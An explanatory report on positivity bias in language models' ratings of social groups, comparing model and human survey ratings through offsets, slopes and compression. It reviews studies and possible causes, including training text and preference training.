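# Positivity bias in language-model ratings of social groups, and how to compare them with human ratings

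## What group ratings measure and what an upward shift does to them

Positivity bias in group ratings is the tendency of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to rate social groups higher than people do on the same survey questions. For example, a person or model might rate the friendliness or capability of women, Muslims, rich people or the residents of a province. Social psychologists have long collected such ratings from people to measure stereotypes. Researchers now also collect them from models, some to learn which stereotypes a model has picked up from its training text and others to see whether a model can stand in for survey respondents.

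Either purpose requires human ratings for comparison, and the model's ratings are often higher. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models about seven groups. On a five-point scale, the average human ratings fell between 2 and 4, and the models' averages between 3 and 4. These ranges could mean that the models rate some of these groups better than people do, that they separate the groups less, or that they rate every group higher by about the same amount. Anyone comparing the two has to rule out the last possibility first, because a general upward shift is easily mistaken for a finding about particular groups.

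### How people rate groups

Much of this research borrows its questions from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). The model reduces group stereotypes to two main dimensions, warmth (how well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). Fiske and colleagues argue that people use these dimensions because, when they meet strangers, they want to know what the strangers intend and whether they can carry it out.

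In their first study, 73 students and 38 other adults rated 23 groups on four words for warmth (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere) and five for competence (competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent), using a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). Averaging over the words and then over the respondents gives each group one rating per dimension. Many groups scored high on one dimension and low on the other. Among the students, a cluster that included Asians, Jews, businesswomen and rich people averaged 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, while a cluster that included housewives, elderly people and blind people averaged 2.49 and 3.62. All nine words are favourable, so a higher number is a better rating.

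Other surveys use a seven-point scale, or ask how much respondents agree with a statement about the group. The arithmetic stays the same, but the relative size of a shift depends on the scale. Half a point is an eighth of the distance from 1 to 5 and a twelfth of the distance from 1 to 7.

The other common instrument is the feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 to 100. The 2024 American National Election Studies questionnaire (CSES, 2025) defines the scale in the usual way. A rating above 50 means the respondent feels favourable and warm toward a person or group, a rating below 50 means they feel unfavourable, and 50 means they feel neither warm nor cold.

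The thermometer records the respondent's own feelings. Fiske and colleagues instead asked participants how American society views each group, telling them to report not their personal beliefs but "how you think they are viewed by others". They did this partly because people change their answers when an honest one might make them look prejudiced, and a question about society reduces that pressure. Their theory is also about stereotypes that a culture shares, which a respondent can report without believing them.

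"Warm" describes the group on a trait scale but the respondent's feeling toward the group on a feeling thermometer, and Fiske and colleagues warn against mixing the two. Someone may think that society sees elderly people as warm without feeling anything in particular about them. A comparison between a model and people therefore needs the same question for both. If a model scores a group higher than people do on a question about society's view, its estimate of public opinion is more favorable than theirs, but that does not mean the model likes the group.

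### Putting a model through the same survey

Researchers turn the questionnaire into a prompt, send it to the model many times and average the numbers in the replies. *STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) did this with the questions of Fiske and colleagues and pooled ten rounds per model. Ostrow and Lopez kept the phrase "as viewed by society" and ran their rating prompt ten times for every combination of group and trait word. They used eleven words per dimension with the models and a shorter list with people, to reduce the burden on respondents.

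Repetition is necessary because a model normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which is why Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) chose that setting in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*. They told ChatGPT to answer as most people in American society would, then asked how American society views each group, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). Asking about society's views also helped because more direct prompts drew more warnings about bias. Even so, when they asked for lists of characteristics, ChatGPT returned only warnings for Black people, one of their 87 categories, so they dropped that category from the ChatGPT analyses. The model's mean and the human mean must cover the same groups,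 because leaving a group out of one mean can look like a shift in the ratings.

Not every study asks models for society's view of a group. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models for their "default impression" of residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions and averaged five repeats. It is unclear which question for human raters that phrase matches, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. Switching from Chinese to English prompts lowered the mean ratings of one model, GLM-5.2, by 0.47 for warmth and 0.74 for competence. The order of the regions changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.83 between the two languages. A half-point gap between model and human ratings is therefore no larger than the shift that a change of prompt language can produce in a single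 model.

### Two quantities that both go by the name of variance

Papers on this subject use "variance" for two different things. One is the variation among answers about a single group, such as how much respondents, or repeated runs of a model, disagree about elderly people. The other, which this report calls spread, is the standard deviation of the mean ratings across groups. Either can be large when the other is zero. If every respondent gives one group a 2 and another a 4, the answers about each group do not vary, but the spread is large. If answers about every group range from 1 to 5 and average 3, the spread is zero.

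The spread between item means and the spread of answers within each item can even move in opposite directions. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) compares three models with human participants on 15 survey items (ordinary questions, not groups). The models' item means were more extreme than the human means, lower on the low items and higher on the high ones, but their answers to each item varied much less than people's did. Reporting only that the models had "less variance" would wrongly suggest that the gaps between items were smaller too.

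People's answers vary because people disagree, whereas a model's answers to one repeated prompt vary because of the temperature setting. Some researchers deliberately add variation by giving the model a series of personas, each with the age, education and other attributes of a real respondent, but this does not restore the human pattern. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) covers 14,000 such synthetic respondents, modelled on participants in the European Social Survey. The personas' attributes accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the models' answers as the same attributes did in people's. The spread of a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to human disagreement, and it does not measure the gaps between groups.

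Researchers interpret the spread of ratings in different ways. Di and colleagues measure bias by the standard deviation across regions, so Claude Sonnet 5, with an average of 0.43, counts as less biased than GLM-5.2, with 0.66. In a comparison with human ratings, a low standard deviation may instead be a departure from the human pattern. A model spread smaller than the human spread is called compression.

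### An equation for the shift

Human raters already differ from one another in level and in spread. Wilcox et al., working with thermometer ratings from the 1984 American National Election Study, found that some respondents give higher temperatures overall and that some use a wider stretch of the scale. The same two differences can separate a model from people, and a third can join them, a departure that concerns one particular group. One equation holds all three:

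model rating of group g = human mean + d + b × (human rating of g − human mean) + remainder for g

The human mean is the average human rating over all groups in the comparison. The offset, d, is the model's mean over those groups minus the human mean. The slope, b, is the difference in the model's ratings that goes with a one-point difference in the human ratings. If b = 0.5, the model tends to rate two groups half a point apart when people rate them a full point apart. The remainder for group g is the model's rating minus the rating that d and b predict. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the b that minimises the sum of the squared remainders. The remainders sum to zero, so a group with a positive remainder is favoured only relative to the other groups in the set.

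Warmth and competence need separate fits, because a model may shift one more than the other, as GLM-5.2 did when the prompt language changed.

Subtracting the human rating from both sides gives the uplift of a group, the amount by which the model rates it above people:

uplift of g = d + (b − 1) × (human rating of g − human mean) + remainder for g

A uniform shift is the case where b = 1 and every remainder is zero. The uplift of every group is then exactly d. Four invented groups show how this differs from the alternatives:

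| Group | Human rating | Uniform shift (b = 1) | Compression (b = 0.5) | Remainders (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| D | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three models have an offset of 0.5, so the average difference alone cannot distinguish them. Under compression, group A gains 1.0 point and group D gains 0.1. Neither group has a remainder, and A gains more only because people rate it low. In the last column, B gains 0.8 and C gains 0.2, a difference that their human ratings do not explain.

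Real data usually mix the three, as two surveys of people show. The Pew Research Center asked American adults to rate religious groups on a thermometer scale in 2014 and again in 2017. The 2014 means below come from Time's *Study: Jews Most Popular Religious Group in the U.S.* Most of the 2017 means come from Pew's *Americans Express Increasingly Warm Feelings Toward Religious Groups*, and those for Jews and Catholics come from The Forward's *Jews Are Best-Liked Religious Group In America*. In the equation, the 2014 ratings replace the human ratings and the 2017 ratings replace the model's.

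| Group | 2014 | 2017 | Change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 63 | 67 | +4 | +1.1 |
| Catholics | 62 | 66 | +4 | +0.8 |
| Evangelical Christians | 61 | 61 | 0 | −3.4 |
| Buddhists | 53 | 60 | +7 | +1.4 |
| Hindus | 50 | 58 | +8 | +1.7 |
| Mormons | 48 | 54 | +6 | −0.9 |
| Atheists | 41 | 50 | +9 | +0.3 |
| Muslims | 40 | 48 | +8 | −1.0 |

The mean rose from 52.25 to 58, so d is 5.75 degrees. The slope is 0.74, and the order of the eight groups did not change. Atheists rose the most, but their remainder is close to zero because the general pattern predicts about that much of a rise for a group that started so low. Evangelical Christians are the clear exception. They stayed at 61, while the pattern predicts 64.4.

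The slope b equals the correlation between the two sets of ratings multiplied by the ratio of the second set's spread to the first's. It can therefore fall below 1 because the second set has a smaller spread, because the groups are ordered or spaced differently in the two sets, or both. In the Pew figures, the correlation is 0.97 and the spread fell from 9.2 to 6.9 degrees, so the smaller spread accounts for nearly all of the shortfall below 1. The slope of 0.74 doesn't explain why the ratings changed. Americans may have come to use the thermometer differently, or they may really have warmed most to the groups they had liked least, and these eight pairs of numbers are not enough to tell which.

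### Four claims and what a uniform shift does to them

People draw four kinds of conclusion from a comparison between a model's ratings and human ones, and a uniform shift affects each differently.

1. The model likes group X more than people do. A uniform shift makes the model's rating higher for X and for every other group by the same amount, so the difference is real but reveals nothing about X in particular.
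2. The model ranks groups as people do. A uniform shift leaves the order untouched, so this claim survives it, although some measures of agreement also penalise a difference in level.
3. The model sees smaller gaps between groups than people do. A uniform shift keeps every gap as it was and cannot produce this result, unless the top of the scale cuts off the highest ratings and pushes those groups together.
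4. The model favours some groups in particular. Under a uniform shift every group has the same uplift, so a positive uplift for one group, or for a handful of groups that a researcher has picked out, is no evidence of favour; the claim needs groups whose ratings rise by more than d and b predict.

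## What comparisons with human raters have found

Few researchers have asked people and models the same questions about the same groups and published both sets of averages. In the most detailed comparison, the models rate most groups higher than people do. The rise is largest for groups that people rate low and small or negative for groups that people rate high, so the models' ratings are both higher overall and compressed into a narrower range. Comparisons that used other scales or targets found smaller, and sometimes downward, shifts.

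### Seven groups on the warmth and competence scales

In the summer of 2024, Ostrow and Lopez surveyed people and three chat-tuned models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini-1.5-flash and Meta's LLaMA-2-7b-chat. They conclude that the models rate the groups more positively overall than people do, but that the groups' relative positions are similar.

The average ratings ranged from 2 to 4 for people but only from 3 to 4 for the models. This is evidence against a uniform shift, which would have kept the range at two points. But those limits are rounded, and they combine three models and two dimensions. *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys* (Ostrow, 2024), the master's thesis on the same survey, gives the averages for each group, so each model can be checked separately. The table below lists the human ratings, each followed by the models' uplifts.

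| Group | Warmth, people | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA | Competence, people | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.55 | +0.46 | +0.31 | +0.10 | 2.62 | +0.61 | +0.23 | +0.62 |
| Men | 2.13 | +0.81 | +0.69 | +0.76 | 3.95 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.40 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 | +0.91 | +0.90 | +0.58 | 2.27 | +0.57 | +0.65 | +0.78 |
| Gay men | 3.10 | +0.32 | +0.20 | +0.49 | 2.98 | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
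| Lesbians | 2.64 | +0.82 | +0.57 | +0.61 | 3.13 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Bisexual people | 2.88 | +0.39 | +0.63 | +0.30 | 2.82 | +0.16 | +0.14 | +0.22 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.03 | 3.72 | +0.04 | −0.22 | −0.17 |

Gemini's warmth rating of heterosexual people is −0.28 here but +0.28 in the table in Ostrow's thesis. This is the only sign we changed. The thesis text ranks that rating second lowest of the seven, which fits only −0.28.

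All three models rate men's competence lower than people do, and a uniform upward shift cannot lower any group. The range points the same way. People's competence ratings run from 2.27 for nonbinary people to 3.95 for men. GPT's offset for competence is 0.22, so a uniform shift would give a range from 2.49 to 4.17, whereas GPT's ratings actually run from 2.84 to 3.90. The same calculation for each model and dimension gives these results:

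| Dimension and rater | Mean | Offset | Range | Spread | Slope b | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, people | 2.88 | | 1.42 | 0.47 | | |
| Warmth, GPT | 3.42 | +0.54 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Warmth, Gemini | 3.31 | +0.43 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Warmth, LLaMA | 3.29 | +0.41 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Competence, people | 3.07 | | 1.68 | 0.59 | | |
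| Competence, GPT | 3.29 | +0.22 | 1.06 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Competence, Gemini | 3.19 | +0.12 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Competence, LLaMA | 3.25 | +0.18 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In all six comparisons, the model's ratings are less spread out than people's, and the slope is well below 1. The three offsets for competence are small, all well under the 0.74 points by which changing the prompt language shifted GLM-5.2's competence ratings.

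Compression can look like a bias specific to one group. LLaMA rates men's competence 0.40 lower than people do, but its offset and slope predict a drop of 0.41 for any group that people rate as high as men, so the drop needs no explanation specific to men. The results for women are less clear. GPT rates their competence 0.61 higher than people do, more than the 0.39 its offset and slope predict, while Gemini rates it 0.23 higher, less than the predicted 0.30. With seven groups and two models that disagree, this is weak evidence that models favour women in particular.

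Ostrow and Lopez describe the rank correlations with human ratings as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. The thesis figures agree, except that LLaMA's warmth ranking is also close to that of human raters. Ostrow and Lopez single out Gemini as divergent because it ranks groups in nearly opposite orders for warmth and competence. However, its competence ranking is the closest of the three models to the human one. Gemini differs from human raters on warmth, ranking heterosexual people sixth instead of second and nonbinary people third instead of sixth.

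GPT's low correlation for warmth depends heavily on one group, nonbinary people, who rank sixth in people's ratings and second in GPT's. Without them, the correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.60. Ostrow does not mention this difference when listing GPT's departures from the survey, so GPT's rating of +0.91 for nonbinary people may be another misprint. The evidence of compression does not depend on that rating, because men and women are at the two ends of GPT's warmth range.

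Differences in procedure could explain some of the compression. The models rated more words per dimension than people did, although a reanalysis with only the best-validated words changed little. Ostrow and Lopez also pooled two rating prompts, and the second, as it appears in their appendix, asks how society views the group without naming a trait. Answers to that question would mix warmth and competence, which would narrow the gaps between groups because most of them are rated higher on one dimension than on the other. Averaging people's ratings over both dimensions leaves a range of only about one point.

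The human baseline also has limits. The 97 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and 79 percent were 35 or younger. Ostrow and Lopez required fluent English but did not select by country. Ostrow notes that these participants rated women's competence and men's warmth well below the levels Fiske and colleagues had found more than twenty years earlier. A lower human rating makes a model's uplift larger, so another sample might have produced smaller uplifts on those two ratings. Model ratings can also differ between studies. Ostrow reports that Jeoung and colleagues, who used somewhat different prompts, found men's warmth and competence closer together in GPT-3.5 than the thesis did.

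### Free descriptions of 87 groups

In the same survey, people and models listed keywords of their own for each group. For nonbinary people, the most frequent human answers were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak". GPT's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". GPT's answers were more positive even without a rating scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers cannot fully explain the upward shift in ratings.

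In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) studied such free descriptions on a much larger scale, using two chat-tuned models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, and one base model, Llama 3. They gave the models 1,366 terms for 87 social categories, such as "wealthy" and "millionaire" for rich people. For each term, they asked for 50 characteristics that most Americans would think describe the group. They then sorted the answers by topic and scored their valence (how favourable the words are) from −1 to +1.

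Mean valence was 0.187 for ChatGPT, 0.262 for Mixtral and −0.03 for Llama 3. The first two were clearly above zero, while Llama 3's did not differ significantly from it. For the human side, Nicolas and Caliskan used an earlier survey of similar design, whose results they give by topic:

| Topic | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.135 | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.078 |
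| Assertiveness | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.257 | −0.060 |
| Occupation | 0.074 | 0.135 | 0.110 | −0.086 |
| Status | 0.061 | 0.289 | 0.328 | 0.066 |
| Sociability | 0.040 | 0.216 | 0.315 | −0.122 |
| Social groups | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.166 | 0.112 |
| Deviance | 0.001 | 0.163 | 0.251 | 0.023 |
| Morality | −0.022 | 0.272 | 0.417 | −0.089 |
| Emotion | −0.055 | 0.270 | 0.327 | 0.021 |
| Beliefs | −0.058 | 0.192 | 0.246 | −0.105 |
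| Geography | −0.072 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Other | −0.080 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.041 |
| Appearance | −0.084 | 0.253 | 0.275 | 0.058 |
| Health | −0.307 | 0.175 | 0.219 | −0.070 |

The human figures average −0.02 if every topic counts equally and +0.02 if topics are weighted by how often people bring them up, so people's descriptions are close to neutral overall either way. ChatGPT is about 0.2 above people and Mixtral about 0.26, while the base model is roughly level with them. This difference between the models is relevant to what causes the shift.

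ChatGPT's average valence exceeds people's by only 0.06 on occupation but by 0.48 on health. Nicolas and Caliskan separately scored whether the words placed a group high or low on a dimension, again from −1 to +1. ChatGPT's health words had a positive average valence but still pointed toward poor health, scoring −0.40 compared with −0.75 for people's words. Some of the higher valence may therefore come from kinder wording for similar content.

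These high-or-low scores can also be compared with the ratings in Ostrow's thesis. ChatGPT's scores were higher than people's by 0.39 for morality and 0.30 for sociability, the two components of warmth. For the two components of competence, its scores were 0.31 higher for ability and almost the same as people's for assertiveness. The average difference was therefore 0.34 for warmth and 0.15 for competence. In the rating survey, GPT-3.5's offset was also more than twice as large for warmth as for competence. Because the two studies used different groups and different kinds of answers, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone that GPT-3.5 raised warmth more than competence.

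The comparison with people is by topic, so it doesn't show how ratings vary across the 87 categories. However, an exploratory analysis by Nicolas and Caliskan gives some evidence about whether models and people order the categories similarly. They used the valence of each model's words to predict how favourably people evaluate the same categories. ChatGPT's words accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the human evaluations, Mixtral's for 29 percent and Llama 3's for 28 percent, equivalent to correlations of about 0.74, 0.54 and 0.53. Llama 3 was closest to people in overall positivity, but ChatGPT best predicted which groups people evaluate more favourably, so a model can be too positive overall and still be the better guide to how groups compare.

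### Thermometer ratings given through personas

ChatGPT 3.5's feeling thermometer ratings came close to the human averages when it answered as detailed personas. Researchers gave the model descriptions of 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, including each person's age, race, income, ideology and party. The model then answered thermometer questions from each respondent's perspective 30 times. For each of the 11 groups rated, its average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups was largely the same.

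Falling within one standard deviation of people's average rating is a loose standard of agreement. One standard deviation is around 20 degrees here, so a model could rate every group 10 degrees too high and still meet it. The model's answers about each group also varied far less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups. This is different from compression, which means smaller differences between the average ratings of different groups.

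Good overall averages also hid errors in opposite directions. The model's simulated partisans rated their own party higher and the other party lower than real partisans do. The average gap between their ratings of the two parties was about 60 degrees, compared with 55 for real partisans. The model exaggerated partisan hostility but did not give warmer ratings in general.

The direction of the error also depends on the model. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares thermometer ratings of the Republican Party from three models with those of survey respondents, divided by the respondents' own party:

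| Respondents | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 24.0 | 19.3 | 36.2 | 25.0 |
| Independents | 40.6 | 46.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Republicans | 66.1 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 54.4 |

GPT-4 comes closest to a uniform shift, with ratings 12 to 16 degrees too high in every row. GPT-3.5 widens the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings from 42 degrees to 67. Falcon-40B narrows it to 29, and its ratings are lower than people's on average, though one degree too high for Democrats. All three models put the respondents in the same order as the survey, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because three values have only six possible orders and the persona's party largely reveals the right one. These figures show how three kinds of respondent rate one party, so they are not a direct test of how a model rates different groups.

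Other survey research has found similar results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little. It also cites work on the World Values Survey in which the direction or size of the models' bias changed by topic. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025), people and models rated the social impression that tweets make, and the models' ratings again varied less than people's.

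### Personal profiles, where models spread their ratings more widely

Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, found the opposite of compression when people and models rated descriptions of individuals, so compression is not a general property of model ratings either. They wrote short profiles of fictional employees, two designed to be socially attractive, two mixed and two unattractive. Attractive profiles had traits such as warmth and give-and-take in relationships, and unattractive ones had traits such as entitlement or aggression. Fourteen models and 198 people used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the profiles on five statements about how socially appealing the person would be.

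Each profile had two versions that differed only in the person's name and pronouns, and this change did not significantly affect the ratings. In the gender-swapped version, people gave the attractive profiles an average of 5.57 and the models gave them 6.23. The mixed profiles averaged 4.31 from people and 4.18 from the models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The unattractive profiles averaged 2.79 from people and 2.22 from the models. The original version produced the same pattern.

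Across all three kinds of profile, people's ratings average 4.22 and the models' average 4.21, so there is almost no offset. The slope, calculated from the profile averages, is about 1.4. The models' ratings were further from the middle than people's in both directions, whereas the models' ratings in Ostrow's data were closer together than people's.

The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.98 in both versions, although the models put the two extremes 4.0 points apart and people put them 2.8 apart. Both can be true because correlation ignores differences in level and spread. The order also differed slightly. The models rated one mixed profile, Theo or Thea, significantly lower than people did, and ranked it below another mixed profile that people had placed beneath it. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that the character's limited warmth and unreliable availability affected the models'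 ratings more, but they did not test those traits separately.

There are good reasons not to apply this result to groups. A profile describes conduct that can be the basis for a low rating, whereas a group's name alone does not. Mahmud and colleagues also wrote the profiles to differ clearly, with help from a language model on the first drafts, and they acknowledge that this may have made agreement easier. The study does show that models readily give people low ratings in some settings. These data do not fit an explanation of positivity bias in which models avoid the bottom of every scale.

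The study also measured how much models differ from one another. In an earlier stage, 34 models rated 12 student profiles, with no human raters. The models ranked the profiles in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models, but their mean ratings ranged from 3.87 for the strictest model to 5.09 for the most lenient. The standard deviation of a model's ratings across the profiles ranged from 1.10 to 2.41, so some models spread their ratings more than twice as widely as others.

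The gap of 1.22 points between the strictest and most lenient models is about 20 percent of the scale's range, while the offsets in Ostrow's data are 3 to 14 percent of the range of the scale used there. If models differ as much in rating groups as in rating individuals, a study of one to three models can establish the offset of those models but not of language models in general.

### How little of this concerns current models

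Few studies have compared people with models from 2025 or 2026 on the same scale for rating groups. Mahmud and colleagues tested recent models, but on individuals. The group ratings come from GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2, and the free descriptions come from models of the same period. The offsets found in these models can't be used to predict the size, or even the direction, of the shift in a newer model.

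Studies of newer models tend not to compare the models' ratings of groups with human ratings. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, observe that studies often call a model's biases human-like without a measure that applies to both models and humans. Their own method applies to both, but it measures associations between words, so it produces no ratings to compare. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for stereotypes of competence, sociability and morality. They had the models assign favourable and unfavourable words to one of two groups and measured bias as a departure from zero, not from a human result. The Chinese regions study by Di and colleagues used models from 2026 but no human raters. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems,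 compared people's and models' judgements of how harmful a stereotype is, not their ratings of the group.

The table below summarizes the comparisons. Each offset is in the units of its own scale, so the sizes cannot be compared across rows.

| Study | Models | Targets | Offset | Spread | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrow and Lopez, warmth (1 to 5) | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5, LLaMA 2 | 7 groups | +0.41 to +0.54 | 0.26 to 0.35; people 0.47 | Rank correlations 0.39 to 0.90 |
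| Ostrow and Lopez, competence (1 to 5) | The same three | 7 groups | +0.12 to +0.22 | 0.22 to 0.40; people 0.59 | Rank correlations 0.70 to 0.96 |
| Nicolas and Caliskan, valence (−1 to +1) | ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B | 87 categories | About +0.2 and +0.26 | No comparison by group | Correlations about 0.74 and 0.54 |
| Nicolas and Caliskan, valence (−1 to +1) | Llama 3, base | 87 categories | About 0 | No comparison by group | Correlation about 0.53 |
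| Election-survey personas, thermometer (0 to 100) | ChatGPT 3.5 | 11 groups | Within one standard deviation for every group | No figure; answers about each group vary too little | Largely the same |
| *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, thermometer (0 to 100) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Falcon-40B | One party, three kinds of respondent | +7, +14 and −6 | Ranges 67, 46 and 29; people 42 | Identical |
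| Mahmud and colleagues, social attraction (1 to 7) | 14 models, averaged | 6 individual profiles | −0.09 and −0.01 | Wider than people's; slopes about 1.3 and 1.4 | Rank correlations 0.89 and 0.94 |

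## Tracing the shift to the model, the question or the people

An offset between the model's average rating and the human average can come from an error in either one. The model may have learned to describe groups favorably, the survey may have offered only positive words, or the human raters may have guessed too low. Several causes can operate at once, and most published comparisons change too many things together to separate them. But each cause implies a different result when a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant.

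### Favourable words in the training text

A model learns word patterns from text, and ordinary text leans positive. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, cite Boucher and Osgood (1969) and Dodds and colleagues (2015) for the finding that positive emotion words are more frequent than negative ones across languages and collections of text. Yet bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. A model that learned how good things are from what people write could therefore inherit a positive skew that people's own judgements lack.

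In one experiment, ten models rated how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People in an earlier version of this task rated gains and losses about equally strongly, but eight of the nine chat-tuned models rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only halfway from neutral to the bottom.

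The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model and had the same skew. Its average rating was about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. An even-handed rater would average zero over the pair, but this model averaged +4.5, about 5 percent of the scale. Assistant training cannot have caused the skew, because the model had none. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary because they had tested the base model earlier with slightly different prompts, and the provider withdrew it before they could repeat the test.

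The evidence on groups, however, suggests that favourable language in general is not enough to make a model describe groups favourably. The base model that Nicolas and Caliskan tested described social groups in neutral terms on average, about as people do. Pleasant words may be common overall but not next to the names of particular groups.

To test this cause, a researcher can give a base model the same rating task as the human raters, then have both rate things that are not groups of people, such as foods or jobs. A skew inherited from language in general should raise the model's ratings of both the groups and the other things.

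### Assistant training

Developers turn a base model into a chat-tuned one by training it on example conversations and then on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one common method, they train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers as people would, and then adjust the chat model until its answers score highly. If people prefer polite and kind answers, the chat model's answers should become kinder.

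Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for this preference directly by having ten open reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had at least 128,000 words and word fragments. In one of the models, "love", "wonder" and "hope" scored near the top, while slurs and words for violent crimes scored at the bottom. The scores also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. A negatively framed question reversed that pattern, so the preference for pleasant words depends on how the question is framed.

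Longer answers that mentioned "Black people", "Jews" or "homosexuals" tended to score low. Christian and colleagues think this may be a side effect of training against harmful answers. A chat model trained on such scores might learn to avoid talking about these groups, and so refuse to rate them instead of rating them highly.

In Nicolas and Caliskan's study, only the chat-tuned models described groups favourably, but the base model came from a different company and had different training text. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. They tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families, each in a base and a chat-tuned version.

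In the first experiment, each prompt described a person and that person's attitude to a group, for example a gay person who dislikes straight people, and the model had to give the person's opinion. A third of the prompts stated a dislike. About a third of the base models' answers contained something negative about the group, roughly matching that share, compared with only about 9 percent of the chat-tuned models' answers.

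Some of this drop came from answers that gave no opinion. The base models stated opinions roughly 13 percentage points more often. But even if every missing opinion would have been negative, that would account for only a little over half of the 24-point drop.

The drop was also largest when the prompt stated a dislike of the group, and the base and chat-tuned versions gave similar answers when it stated a liking. On a rating scale, the same pattern would raise the ratings of low-rated groups and leave those of high-rated groups nearly unchanged, producing both a positive offset and compression. A general preference for pleasant words would have affected other topics too, but when Lyman and colleagues asked for opinions on cargo shorts, the two versions did not differ significantly in negativity.

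The second experiment compared the models with people. The models took on the characteristics of 1,322 survey respondents and, like the respondents, gave four words for typical Democrats and four for typical Republicans. The base models' words were less favourable than the respondents', and the chat-tuned models' words were more favourable. Respondents and base models both used more negative words for Republicans than for Democrats, and this gap was much smaller in the chat-tuned models. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the answers were refusals, so refusals cannot explain the result.

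This is the best evidence that assistant training causes the shift, though it has two weaknesses. The chat-tuned models received differently worded prompts with an extra instruction, because they tend to reply to an unfinished sentence instead of completing it. The models also answered in words instead of giving ratings on a scale, and GPT-4o classified those words as positive or negative.

Preference training does not always push towards the favourable. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that it weakened the sentiment of summaries by 25 to 40 percent, depending on the method. Pulling everything towards neutral would compress group ratings, and it would also raise their average if people's average were below the neutral point. It is possible to work out by how much. If a model pulls every rating towards the midpoint of a five-point scale, then:

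model rating = 3 + b × (human rating − 3)

offset = (1 − b) × (3 − human mean)

With the human means and slopes from the survey by Ostrow and Lopez, a pull towards the neutral rating of 3 would give offsets between −0.05 and +0.07. The measured offsets were all larger, so a pull towards neutral can explain why those ratings are compressed but not why they are higher. To reproduce both effects, the ratings would have to shrink towards a point between 3.3 and 4.0, as if the models had a mildly favourable default.

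The effect of assistant training probably also differs between model families. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares whether base and chat-tuned versions of models put a culture's norms or a person's preferences first. Training moved Llama clearly and Qwen slightly towards preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms. Comparing one base model with its chat-tuned version is not enough to establish how training affects group ratings in general.

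A more favorable rating also doesn't mean that a model's other associations with a group have changed. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that preference training was inadequate for reducing bias in the models it tested. It also cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models with preference training had the strongest covert racial biases (those that direct questions do not bring out).

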